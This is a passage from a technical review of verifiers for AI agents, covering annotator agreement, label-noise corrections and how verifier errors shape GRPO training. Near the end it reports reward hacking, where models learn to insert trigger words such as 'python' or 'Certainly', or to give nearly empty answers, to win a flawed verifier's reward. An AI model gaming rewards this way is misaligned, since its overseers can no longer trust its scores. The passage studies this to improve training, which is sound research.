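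The comparison with other verifiers has the same problem. On these trajectories, WebVoyager's judge had a kappa of 0.13 and WebJudge 0.26, but both were measured against labels that the annotators had revised after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning and not the other verifiers'. The Universal Verifier also led on the team's other 140 trajectories, which in-house experts labelled, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on the revisions. Its false positive rate was low with both sets of labels, at 0.05 with the original labels and 0.04 with the revised ones. Its false negative rate depends heavily on the choice of labels, falling from 0.62 with the original labels to 0.35 with the revised ones.

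### Correction or anchoring?

The annotators may have changed their labels because the verifier pointed out real errors, or because they deferred to it. One annotator's comments support the first explanation, since they describe errors that anyone with the record can check. In one task, the agent had to list the neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. It found the right page and extracted the names, but left them out of its final answer. In another, the agent listed services at a UPS pickup location. The annotator accepted them at first because they sounded like normal UPS services, then went back to the screenshots and found that none of them appeared there.

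The annotators still disagreed with the verifier on 10 of the 106 trajectories, including six that they considered successes.

Nobody independently checked whether the changed labels were right. The Universal Verifier rejected almost a third of the successes in the in-house set, so some of its 18 rejections of apparent successes were probably mistakes. An annotator who trusted it could have changed a correct label to a wrong one. The study also had no control group that saw deliberately wrong verdicts.

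Distinguishing correction from anchoring requires items with known answers, which Huang and colleagues had. After the experts labelled the test claims alone, they reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and reasons. The researchers did not tell the experts how good the agent was, but warned them that its output and their own labels both contained errors. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

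| Expert's first label | Agent's label | Claims | Expert right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |

With the agent's help, experts corrected 32 labels. In the 23 cases where the agent was wrong and the expert was right, the expert kept the correct label 19 times and switched to the wrong one four times. This is good evidence that people can use a model's reasoning without copying its verdict, at least when they know the subject and expect the model to make mistakes.

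The 16 claims that both the expert and the agent got wrong are more worrying, because none of them improved. Huang and colleagues send a claim back to the expert only if the agent disputes the label, so in most of these cases the expert probably had no reason to look again. After such a review, the labels are more accurate on average, but the remaining errors are ones the agent also makes.

These results may not apply to the web trajectories. Most of the test claims contained a planted error, so an agent that was wrong had usually approved a false claim. The experiment therefore mainly shows that experts don't readily give up a correct objection. The risk with the Universal Verifier is instead that it may persuade an annotator that a sound trajectory has a fault. The test included only 23 supported claims, so it provides little evidence of how well people resist such persuasion.

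### Different standards survive the evidence

The two-stage labels also show that a verifier's reasoning can settle some disagreements about the outcome. The two annotators disagreed about the outcome of 21 of 103 trajectories before seeing the verdict and 18 afterwards. They disagreed about the process, meaning how well the agent had worked, on 28 trajectories both times. Kappa before the verdict was also lower for the process than for the outcome, at 0.45.

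This would make sense if outcome disagreements often come from oversights and process disagreements more often come from different standards. A reader who learns that the final answer left out the list of maps can see that the task failed, but learning that the agent gave up after one blocked page still leaves the reader to decide how much effort was reasonable. Rosset and colleagues also regard process judgements as more subjective. The evidence is thin, though, because outcome disagreements changed by only three trajectories.

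### Human-approved successes that fail a second check

An expert from the same team re-examined human labels in another dataset, AgentRewardBench, which contains 1,302 web trajectories labeled by experts. The expert randomly sampled 30 trajectories that the original annotators had marked as successful and in which the agent had finished within its step limit, and rejected eight of them. In one of the eight, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile phone screenshot.

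Rosset and colleagues call this 27% a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted trajectories that were wrong, so the original labels had a precision of 73%. With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly lie between about 14% and 44%.

The eight rejections are also one person's judgement. The expert applied the team's guidelines for outcomes, which may be stricter than those the original annotators used, so some of the eight may reflect different standards. The mobile screenshot looks like a plain oversight. The expert did not re-examine any failures, so the check could not find good trajectories that the original annotators rejected.

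Software tasks avoid the question of standards, because a program decides whether the agent succeeded. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent tried to fix real software bugs, and each project's own tests showed whether the fix worked. A human annotator with a background in software engineering then read 40 of the agent's trajectories, 30 failed and 10 successful, without knowing the results. The annotator had to mark the first mistake in each, or report that there was none.

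The annotator found no mistake in 7 of the 30 failed trajectories and marked a mistake in one of the ten successful ones. If "no mistake" counts as acceptance, the false positive rate is 23% and the true positive rate is 90%. At a pass rate of 5%, these rates would give a precision of about 17%. This measure is a little unfair because the annotator was looking for a mistake, not predicting the result, and the sample is small. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same pages and instructions, found no mistake in 11 of the 30 failures.

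Careful readers can miss a mistake partly because it often looks harmless. Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent many times from different points in its failed trajectories and measured how often it went on to succeed. In 35 of 47 failures, its chance of success dropped most sharply at or before its first change to the code. Typically, the agent read a file and settled on the wrong explanation of the bug. This step was ordinary, and in seven of the 47 trajectories no error message or failed test followed it.

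Annotators may also mark a step that did not cause the failure. For ten of the steps that the human annotator marked, the researchers compared the agent's chance of success just before and just after the step, and in five cases they found no drop. These five steps may still contain mistakes, but on this measure they did not make the failure more likely.

### Why agreement is not correctness

For yes-or-no labels with a right answer, the gap between agreement and accuracy is easy to calculate. Let $A$ be the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $w$ the share on which both are wrong. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy is therefore

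$$\text{accuracy} = (A - w) + \frac{1 - A}{2} = \frac{1 + A}{2} - w$$

If two annotators agree on 80% of items, their average accuracy is at most 90%. That maximum falls to 85% if they give the same wrong answer on 5% of items, and to 70% if they do so on 20%. We can't tell these cases apart from the agreement rate alone.

If the annotators made their mistakes independently, $w$ would be small. Two equally accurate annotators who agree on 80% of items would each be right on about 89% of them, and both would be wrong on only about 1%. But people who read the same trajectory tend to miss the same things, such as the fact that a confidently worded final paragraph leaves out what the user asked for.

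The web trajectories allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. If all 31 changes from success to failure were corrections, at least 31 of the first judgements were wrong. The annotators disagreed on 21 trajectories, which account for at most 21 of these errors. The other ten or more must come from trajectories on which both annotators were wrong, so there were at least five of those, or about 5% of the 103. Independent mistakes would have produced one or two such trajectories. The true number could be lower if some of the changes were due to anchoring.

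Overall agreement can also be high when errors are concentrated in one kind of label. AgentRewardBench's annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. If the re-check is representative, about 83 of the 312 success labels on runs where the agent finished within its limit are wrong. These wrong labels are only 6% of the whole dataset, so they are compatible with high overall agreement. But if a developer uses only the runs with those success labels, for example as training examples, about 27% of them will be mislabelled.

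Models can agree with each other for similar reasons, so the judgments of two models from the same family are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. Shen and colleagues also had several models mark the first mistake in 57 trajectories, 47 failed and 10 successful. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two closely related OpenAI models, gave the same answer on 52 of them. Yet each marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful trajectories. In the failed ones, each model marked 46 steps, and the agent's chance of success did not drop at 30 of them.

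A second human annotator may not be independent of the first. Huang and colleagues found in their pilot that annotators from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the main annotator because they were less sure of the subject. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

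## How wrong labels change a trained verifier

Training brings a verifier's verdicts as close as possible to labels like those in the previous section, including the mistaken ones. Isolated mistakes mostly slow training down. But if annotators repeatedly pass the same kind of flawed trajectory, the verifier learns to pass it too.

### What the verifier learns

The verifier estimates the probability $p$ that each trajectory is correct. In training, the penalty for each estimate is $-\log p$ if the label is "correct" and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is "incorrect". For an estimate of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the label is "correct" and 2.30 if it is "incorrect".

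Some trajectories look the same to the verifier. If a share $q$ of them has the label "correct", their average penalty is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so the verifier learns how often such trajectories are labeled "correct". If every label is right, that is also how often the trajectories are correct.

Now suppose some labels are wrong. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that one of these trajectories is correct, $\rho_0$ the chance that an incorrect trajectory gets the label "correct", and $\rho_1$ the chance that a correct one gets the label "incorrect". These *flip rates* are the annotators' own false positive and false negative rates. The label "correct" then goes to a share $1-\rho_1$ of the correct trajectories and a share $\rho_0$ of the incorrect ones:

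$$q = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta + \rho_0(1-\eta) = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\eta$$

The table applies this to 100 attempts at easy-to-check questions and 100 at hard-to-check ones. In each group, 20 attempts are correct, so $\eta = 0.2$.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rates $\rho_0$, $\rho_1$ | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.10 |
| Correct attempts labelled "correct" (of 20) | 19 | 18 |
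| Incorrect attempts labelled "correct" (of 80) | 4 | 36 |
| What the verifier learns | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 | reject | accept |

The verifier accepts the hard attempts even though four out of five are wrong. The flip rates are invented, but 0.45 is realistic because WebVoyager's judge had a false positive rate that high.

Collecting more labels in the same way does not help. With 100 labels from the hard group, there is a little under a one-in-five chance that fewer than half of the attempts would be labelled "correct", and the verifier would then rightly reject them. With 10,000 labels, this would almost never happen.

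The verdict on the hard group is wrong because the two flip rates differ. If both were 0.45, the labels would be little better than coin tosses, but the verifier would learn 0.47 and still reject. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the general result: if the two rates are equal for each item and below one half, the best decision stays the same, even if the rates vary between items. Unequal rates in effect move the cut-off. A verifier that accepts anything above 0.5 is really accepting trajectories with

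$$\eta > \frac{0.5-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

This is 50% in the easy group but only 11% in the hard group.

Equal flip rates are harmless only if the cut-off is 0.5. Suppose a developer wants to accept only trajectories that are at least 90% likely to be correct. If both flip rates are 0.3, even a trajectory that is certainly correct is labelled "correct" only 70% of the time. A verifier that learns these labels accurately would score it at 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.9 would reject everything. The claim that equal flip rates are harmless also assumes a model flexible enough to learn the right pattern. According to *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), even mild noise with equal rates can make very simple models do little better than guessing.

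### Correcting for known flip rates

A developer who knows the flip rates can reverse the calculation, just as they can use a verifier's error rates to recover the true pass rate from its acceptance rate. The formula is $\eta = (q-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$, which gives the true value of 0.20 for the hard group.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, build this correction into training. Let $L_1$ be the penalty that an estimate would incur under the label "correct", and $L_0$ the penalty under "incorrect". They replace the two penalties with:

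$$\text{label "correct":}\quad \frac{(1-\rho_0)L_1-\rho_1 L_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1} \qquad\qquad \text{label "incorrect":}\quad \frac{(1-\rho_1)L_0-\rho_0 L_1}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

On average over the labelling errors, the new penalty equals the penalty under the true label. In the hard group, each "correct" label contributes $1.22L_1 - 0.22L_0$ and each "incorrect" label contributes $2L_0 - L_1$. The 54 "correct" labels and 46 "incorrect" labels add up to $20L_1 + 80L_0$, the same total as 20 correct and 80 incorrect attempts with true labels.

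A simpler correction is to move the cut-off. In the hard group, a trajectory with an even chance of being correct gets the label "correct" with probability 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.675. The verifier should therefore accept only trajectories it scores above 0.675, so a score of 0.54 is too low. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two kinds of mistakes differently in training has the same effect.

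Both corrections need more data, because dividing by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ magnifies random variation in the labels. In the hard group, estimating the share of correct attempts takes nearly eight times as many labels as it would with true labels. If the two flip rates add up to 1, correct and incorrect trajectories get the label "correct" equally often, so no amount of data can separate them.

In an experiment on synthetic data, the methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. But the researchers had flipped the labels themselves at fixed rates, so the data matched the theory. With real labels, the error rates have to be estimated, which requires some true labels, several noisy labels for each item, or further assumptions. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this estimation the bottleneck in using such methods.

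### Why one average rate fails

Flip rates also vary between items. If four fifths of a training set comes from the easy group above and one fifth from the hard group, the average flip rates are 0.13 for $\rho_0$ and 0.06 for $\rho_1$. The table shows what happens if the developer applies these averages to every trajectory.

| | Share labelled "correct" | Corrected with the group's own rates | Corrected with the average rates |
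|---|---|---|---|
| Easy group | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Hard group | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Whole set | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The average rates give the right result for the whole set, so a check on the total would not reveal that the verifier still accepts the hard group and has become too strict on the easy group.

Flip rates that vary with difficulty can also make a verifier rank trajectories in the wrong order. An easy trajectory with a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.50, while a hard one with a 20% chance scores 0.54. This matters little when a developer chooses among attempts at one question, since their flip rates are probably similar. But if the developer keeps the highest-scoring trajectories across many questions, incorrect trajectories on hard questions may rank first.

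Menon and colleagues show that the correction remains valid if each item has its own pair of flip rates. They expect human annotators to make more errors on harder items. But *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) notes that estimating a rate for each item is generally difficult, so most correction methods assume that the rates do not depend on the item. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this assumption failed a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset.

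A practical compromise is to estimate the rates separately for each level of difficulty. Suppose experts thoroughly check 200 hard trajectories and find that 160 are incorrect. Comparing their results with the original labels would give $\rho_0$ to within about eight percentage points. For measured values between 0.37 and 0.53, the corrected estimate for the hard group would lie between 0.03 and 0.32, which is imprecise but low enough to reject. The rates would still vary within each group. For example, annotators may catch a wrong date but miss a condition that the agent never checked.

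### Training a detector on four kinds of noise

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) tests how much wrong labels harm a trained detector. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers by language models to questions that come with reference passages. A detector has to decide whether the passages support the whole answer, and for 35% of the answers they don't. This is simpler than judging an agent's trajectory, but the passages can be as long as 94,000 characters, and individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses the majority of several annotators' labels as the "clean" label for each answer.

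They then trained a detector with 7 billion parameters on the clean labels and on four noisy versions, and always tested it on clean labels. F1 in the table combines precision and recall in finding unsupported answers.

| Training labels | How the noise arises | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Model-made | a model judge labels every answer | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting annotators | all the dissenting labels of randomly chosen annotators replace the majority's | 0.638 | 69.8% |
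| Dissenting labels | randomly chosen minority labels replace the majority's | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | randomly chosen labels change to their opposite | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four kinds of noise lowered F1, but by no more than 0.032, and the differences between them are too small to support a ranking. The test set has 645 answers, so each accuracy has a margin of error of more than three percentage points. The detector trained on random flips also has both the lowest F1 and the highest accuracy. The paper's introduction says that item-dependent noise does significant harm, unlike random noise. Its results section reports no significant difference between the two, which fits the numbers better.

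The amounts of noise may also differ. Chen and colleagues put every kind of noise at 15%, but they also report that the model-made labels are 74.9% accurate, or about 25% noise. The model-made labels still lowered F1 the least.

The experiment probably underestimates the harm a developer would see in practice, because the researchers chose each detector's cut-off to maximize F1 on the clean test labels. Much of the harm from unequal flip rates comes from a shift in the cut-off, which a developer who has only noisy labels can't correct this way.

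The model-made labels also err in a less dangerous direction than those in the worked example. The judge's published scores imply that it passed about 18% of the unsupported answers and rejected about 29% of the supported ones, so a verifier trained on such labels would tend to be too strict. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when labellers mostly err by accepting wrong answers.

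Detectors that use few labels were less affected. A judge prompted with three labelled examples had an F1 between 0.685 and 0.692 whether the labels were clean or noisy. A judge prompted with no examples scored 0.694, higher than the small detector trained on clean labels, so training that detector was not worthwhile on this benchmark.

### Automatic labels for reasoning steps

Label noise had a much larger effect on process reward models, which are verifiers that mark each step of a mathematical solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained such verifiers in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Human labels for each step are expensive, so developers often use *Monte Carlo estimation*. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that step eight times. If at least one continuation reaches the known final answer,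 the step is labelled "correct".

This measures whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. If a step is wrong but the model corrects the error in 20% of its continuations, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time, so the wrong step will usually be labeled "correct". If a step is right but the rest of the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and the right step will then be labeled "incorrect". Both flip rates therefore depend on the problem and on the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also finds that the labels overestimate correctness when a model revises its work and corrects errors.

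The verifiers got worse as Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed for a step to pass. A stricter rule passes fewer wrong steps but rejects more correct ones.

The researchers compared verifiers trained on three kinds of labels. Monte Carlo estimation and a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, each labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, an existing dataset with about 264,000 examples. Each verifier had to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none, and a perfect score was 100. The columns are ordered from school problems to olympiad problems.

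| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best verifier on school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, that verifier found the first error in only 12% of the flawed solutions and passed only 54% of the correct ones. This pattern would be expected if both flip rates rise with difficulty. Monte Carlo and the model judge labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing either with the human labels. Humans labelled different solutions, so some of the advantage of human labels may come from the solutions themselves.

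A larger set of Monte Carlo labels seemed to help. A verifier trained on an older set of 440,000 examples averaged 28.9, compared with 40.1 for one trained on the newer, larger set. But different models wrote the two sets, so size may not explain the whole gain. Even the larger set produced a worse verifier than a third as many human labels did.

### Keeping only labels on which two methods agree

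Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. The verifier trained on them was clearly better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. It was about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels, so at this scale the filter mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

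For their final verifiers, the team started with 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on average, while Qwen2.5-72B, the much larger model that had acted as judge, scored 61.2 when prompted to do the same test. A verifier can therefore outperform one of its labellers, probably because the second method removes many of the first one's mistakes.

How well this works depends on the flip rates. Suppose two labellers make independent mistakes, each with the rates of the hard group, $\rho_0 = 0.45$ and $\rho_1 = 0.10$. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 of them correct, the labellers agree on 568:

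- They both label 324 attempts "correct", of which 162 are correct and 162 incorrect.
- They both label 244 attempts "incorrect", of which 2 are correct and 242 incorrect.

After keeping only attempts whose labels agree, half of the "correct" labels are right, up from a third, and nearly all the "incorrect" labels are right. But 57% of the remaining attempts are labelled "correct", so a verifier trained on them still accepts the hard group. The filter works much better at lower flip rates. Here it reduces the share of incorrect attempts labelled "correct" only from 0.45 to 0.40, but it would reduce a share of 0.20 to 0.06.

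With flip rates of 0.05, the labellers agree on about 90% of the easy attempts but only 57% of the hard ones, so the filter also reduces the share of hard questions, which the developer may care about most. If the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, the filter keeps more wrong labels than calculated here.

### How a verifier with biased labels passes its test

Developers often set aside some of their labelled data for testing. If the same process produced the training and test labels, the verifier can score higher on the test by repeating the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the 36 wrong attempts labelled "correct" in the hard group all end with a confident summary, and the verifier learns to accept attempts that end this way. The table compares three verifiers on those 100 attempts.

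| Verifier | Accuracy on the recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces every recorded label | 100% | 62% |
| Makes no mistakes | 62% | 100% |
| Accepts everything | 54% | 20% |

The first verifier has a measured false positive rate of zero, but its true rate is 45%. A developer who relied on this test would choose it over the perfect verifier.

The Qwen study contains a milder case. Developers commonly test a process reward model by having it choose the best of eight solutions to each problem, then counting how many choices have the right final answer. On this test, the verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on the model judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. The gaps are small, but the ranking is the reverse of the one for finding errors. Like the Monte Carlo labels, this test depends on the final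 answer, so it gives no credit for noticing a wrong step in a solution that ends with the right answer.

The error-finding benchmark includes 521 solutions with a right answer and a flawed step. The published percentages imply that a verifier trained on the older Monte Carlo set found the error in 19 of them, the one trained on human labels found it in 174, and the final Qwen verifier of the same size found it in 290.

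*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful test. The researchers trained a small model to predict whether a language model would solve a mathematics problem, and used GPT-4o mini to label the training data. They studied two language models. For one, people labelled the test answers, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o mini's on 91% to 95% of the answers, depending on the dataset. For the other, GPT-4o mini also labelled the test answers, and the researchers advise caution about those results.

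Chen and colleagues measured the bias by scoring the same detectors against clean and noisy test labels. The prompted judge with three examples was 73.8% accurate on the clean labels, but scored 93.0% when the test labels came from a model judge with nearly the same instructions. The fine-tuned detector, trained on clean human labels, dropped from 72.7% to 68.5% with the same change in test labels. The gap between the two detectors therefore grew from about one percentage point to more than 24.

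Random flips in the test labels lowered the prompted judge's score to 65.6%, close to the 66.7% expected if 15% of the labels changed at random. This kind of noise makes good verifiers look worse than they are, but it doesn't favour a verifier that shares the labeller's mistakes.

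## What a mistaken verifier does to the agents trained with it

When a verifier's verdicts serve as rewards, its mistakes change the agent as well as the agent's score. In reinforcement learning from verdicts, an agent attempts each training question several times and the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt. Training then makes accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares attempts at the same question. With a reward $r_i$ of 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ gets the *advantage*

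$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the whole attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose an agent attempts the novelist question eight times and one attempt is correct. With correct verdicts, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the verifier also accepts an attempt that answers "Tove Lindqvar", the two accepted attempts get 1.73 each. If it accepts only the Lindqvar attempt, that attempt gets the full 2.65, even though it confused a burial with a death. If it rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question.

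### Random errors mostly slow training down

Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error *random* if it depends only on whether the attempt is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on some property of the attempt, such as its format or a keyword. An agent can learn to exploit only systematic errors, by producing the property that earns rewards.

With random errors, correct attempts receive an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and wrong ones receive the false positive rate (FPR). GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only the difference between the two matters:

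$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Flip rates shrink the signal in a verifier's training labels by the same factor. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, $J$ is 0.5, and the agent learns roughly half as fast as it would from perfect verdicts. The agent learns nothing if $J$ is zero and learns to give wrong answers if $J$ is negative. The formula is only approximate for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of each update.

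Slower learning is still a problem, especially on hard questions. At a pass rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt. A perfect verifier rejects all eight, so these groups have no effect on training. A verifier with an FPR of 0.1 accepts at least one wrong attempt in 57% of them, and the resulting updates can only reinforce wrong attempts. These updates cancel out over many groups if the verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong attempt. A developer limited to a small number of attempts may not train on enough groups for this to happen.

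This could explain a puzzling result from Gupta and Joshi's experiment on code. Reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within two points of clean training, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A group of eight rejections has no effect on training, and reversing all of them produces eight acceptances, which also have no effect. Reversing only one of them rewards a wrong attempt.

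### How much error training tolerates

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 problems after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions ($J = 0.2$), compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although $J$ was higher, at 0.4, and the formula predicts only slower learning.

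Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, investigated why label noise harms some models more than others. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and corrupted the reference answers to as many as 90% of the questions. Qwen's test results on graph puzzles and Llama's on mathematics declined once at least half the reference answers were wrong. The researchers attribute the differences to earlier training. Qwen's developers had trained it on large amounts of mathematics, and noisy rewards harmed it less in mathematics and science than on graph puzzles, which are rare in training data.

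Llama's rewards in training stayed about equally high whatever share of the reference answers was wrong. Where a reference answer was wrong, Llama could earn the reward only by giving that same wrong answer, so it was probably memorising these answers. Rahman and colleagues found that models prone to memorising often reach the right answer through steps that don't support it. A small Llama model that had failed to generalise under noisy rewards succeeded when they first trained it on additional mathematics and on solutions with explicit reasoning.

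Qwen models may tolerate mistaken rewards partly because of skills they already have. Rahman and colleagues mention earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones. If training mainly brings out existing skills, reward accuracy matters less. An agent that has to learn something new from its rewards may be less tolerant of mistakes.

These experiments introduce errors artificially. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared real verifiers. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. In each run, a different model marked the answers against a rubric, and three frontier models then scored the results. As a verifier, the open model Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the frontier judges. Models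 trained with Gemma scored one point lower on average than those trained with the best verifier in each setting. Choosing the verifier by an even cheaper method left them 2.7 points below the best on average, and 6.2 points below in the worst medical setting.

The title claims somewhat more than this evidence supports. The researchers selected Gemma after seeing which runs had gone well, and they never trained a model with the frontier judges, so the study cannot show that training with Gemma works as well as training with those judges.

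The study also shows that a verifier's overall score is a poor guide to the results of training with it. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 against the frontier judges' verdicts. Training with Gemma gave one of the best results, but training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before. Plesner and colleagues do not establish why. The 8-billion-parameter model was being marked by a copy of itself, and it may have learned to make errors that the copy consistently missed. Conversely, a verifier that is equally too strict with every answer to a question scores badly on agreement but does little harm, because GRPO only compares answers with each other.

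### Wrong reference answers the agent can and cannot reach

Wrong reference answers (labels) also affect training, and the harm depends on whether the model ever gives the same wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *inactive* if the model cannot produce it and *active* if it can. If the label is inactive, every attempt is marked wrong, so the question has no effect. If it is active, training rewards the attempts that reach the wrong answer and penalises the correct ones.

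Suppose the model that wrote the novelist question had stored a misprinted name that belongs to nobody. No agent would give that name, so no agent would earn a reward. If the model had instead misread the obituary and stored "Tove Lindqvar", every agent that made the same mistake would earn a reward. It is therefore a bad idea to pair a question-writing model with an agent that has similar weaknesses.

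Inactive labels can still reduce how much a model learns. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on six tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were inactive, but only to 36.1% when 50% were. It is unclear why the difference is so large if inactive labels only waste attempts, especially since Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models learn nearly as much mathematics from 8 problems as from 2,048.

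The team's remedy, Online Label Refinement, uses the model's own attempts to replace doubtful labels. It relies on the observation that early in training, accuracy rises on wrongly labelled questions as well as on correctly labelled ones, probably because skills learned on the latter carry over. Later, the wrongly labelled questions fall behind. The method has three steps:

1. For the first few passes through the data, train on the given labels. For each question, record the model's most common answer and the share of attempts that give it.
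2. After that, replace the label with the most common answer if its share has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the earlier passes.
3. Otherwise, keep the given label.

With half the labels inactive, the method raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across noise levels from 10% to 90%, the average gain on the mathematics tests was 3.6 percentage points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. Some active labels in such experiments may be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a team that used a model's rejected answers as labels that were meant to be wrong, and found that 16.4% of them were correct.

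The method's theory assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. On a question with a pass rate of 5%, the most common answer may well be a shared mistake. As training continues, the model could become more confident in that mistake, and the method would then replace a correct label with a wrong one.

### False positives cost more than false negatives

According to the formula for $J$, a false positive rate of 10% should do as much harm as a false negative rate of 10%. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Illusion of Diversity*, a study of how to make a model explore more varied solutions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, adding one kind of error at a time. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six tests when trained with ordinary GRPO.

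| Error rate | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| 5% | 48.2% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 47.8% | 46.8% |

At 10%, false positives lowered the score by 1.6 percentage points and false negatives by 0.6. Each figure is the average of three runs, and clean runs varied by about half a point, so the differences at 5% could be due to chance. The 10% result is more convincing because the team's own training method showed the same pattern, with losses of 1.8 and 0.7 points. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar finding for code by Rad and colleagues. With $J$ at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

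The difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives is probably larger on hard questions. If 5% of 1,000 attempts are correct, a false positive rate of 10% rewards 95 wrong attempts, while a false negative rate of 10% withholds the reward from only 5 correct ones.

### Errors that the agent learns to produce

Systematic false positives can ruin training even if they are rare at the start. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the verifier instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because using it brought too little extra reward.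 The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

An FPR measured before training can therefore be much too low for later in training. If 1% of wrong attempts contain something that the verifier always accepts, they add at most one percentage point to the FPR. Training makes these attempts more common, which raises the FPR. Model judges have failed this way too, and some training runs ended in nearly empty answers that the judge accepted.

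The difference between random and systematic errors reconciles most of the results. Random grading errors partly average out across attempts, whereas errors that always favour one kind of wrong answer teach the agent to give it. A wrong reference answer falls between these cases. It always favours the same wrong answer to one question, so an agent can memorise that answer, but unrelated mistakes on different questions do not teach a general habit. If many of the wrong references came from the same misreading, the agent could learn that misreading.

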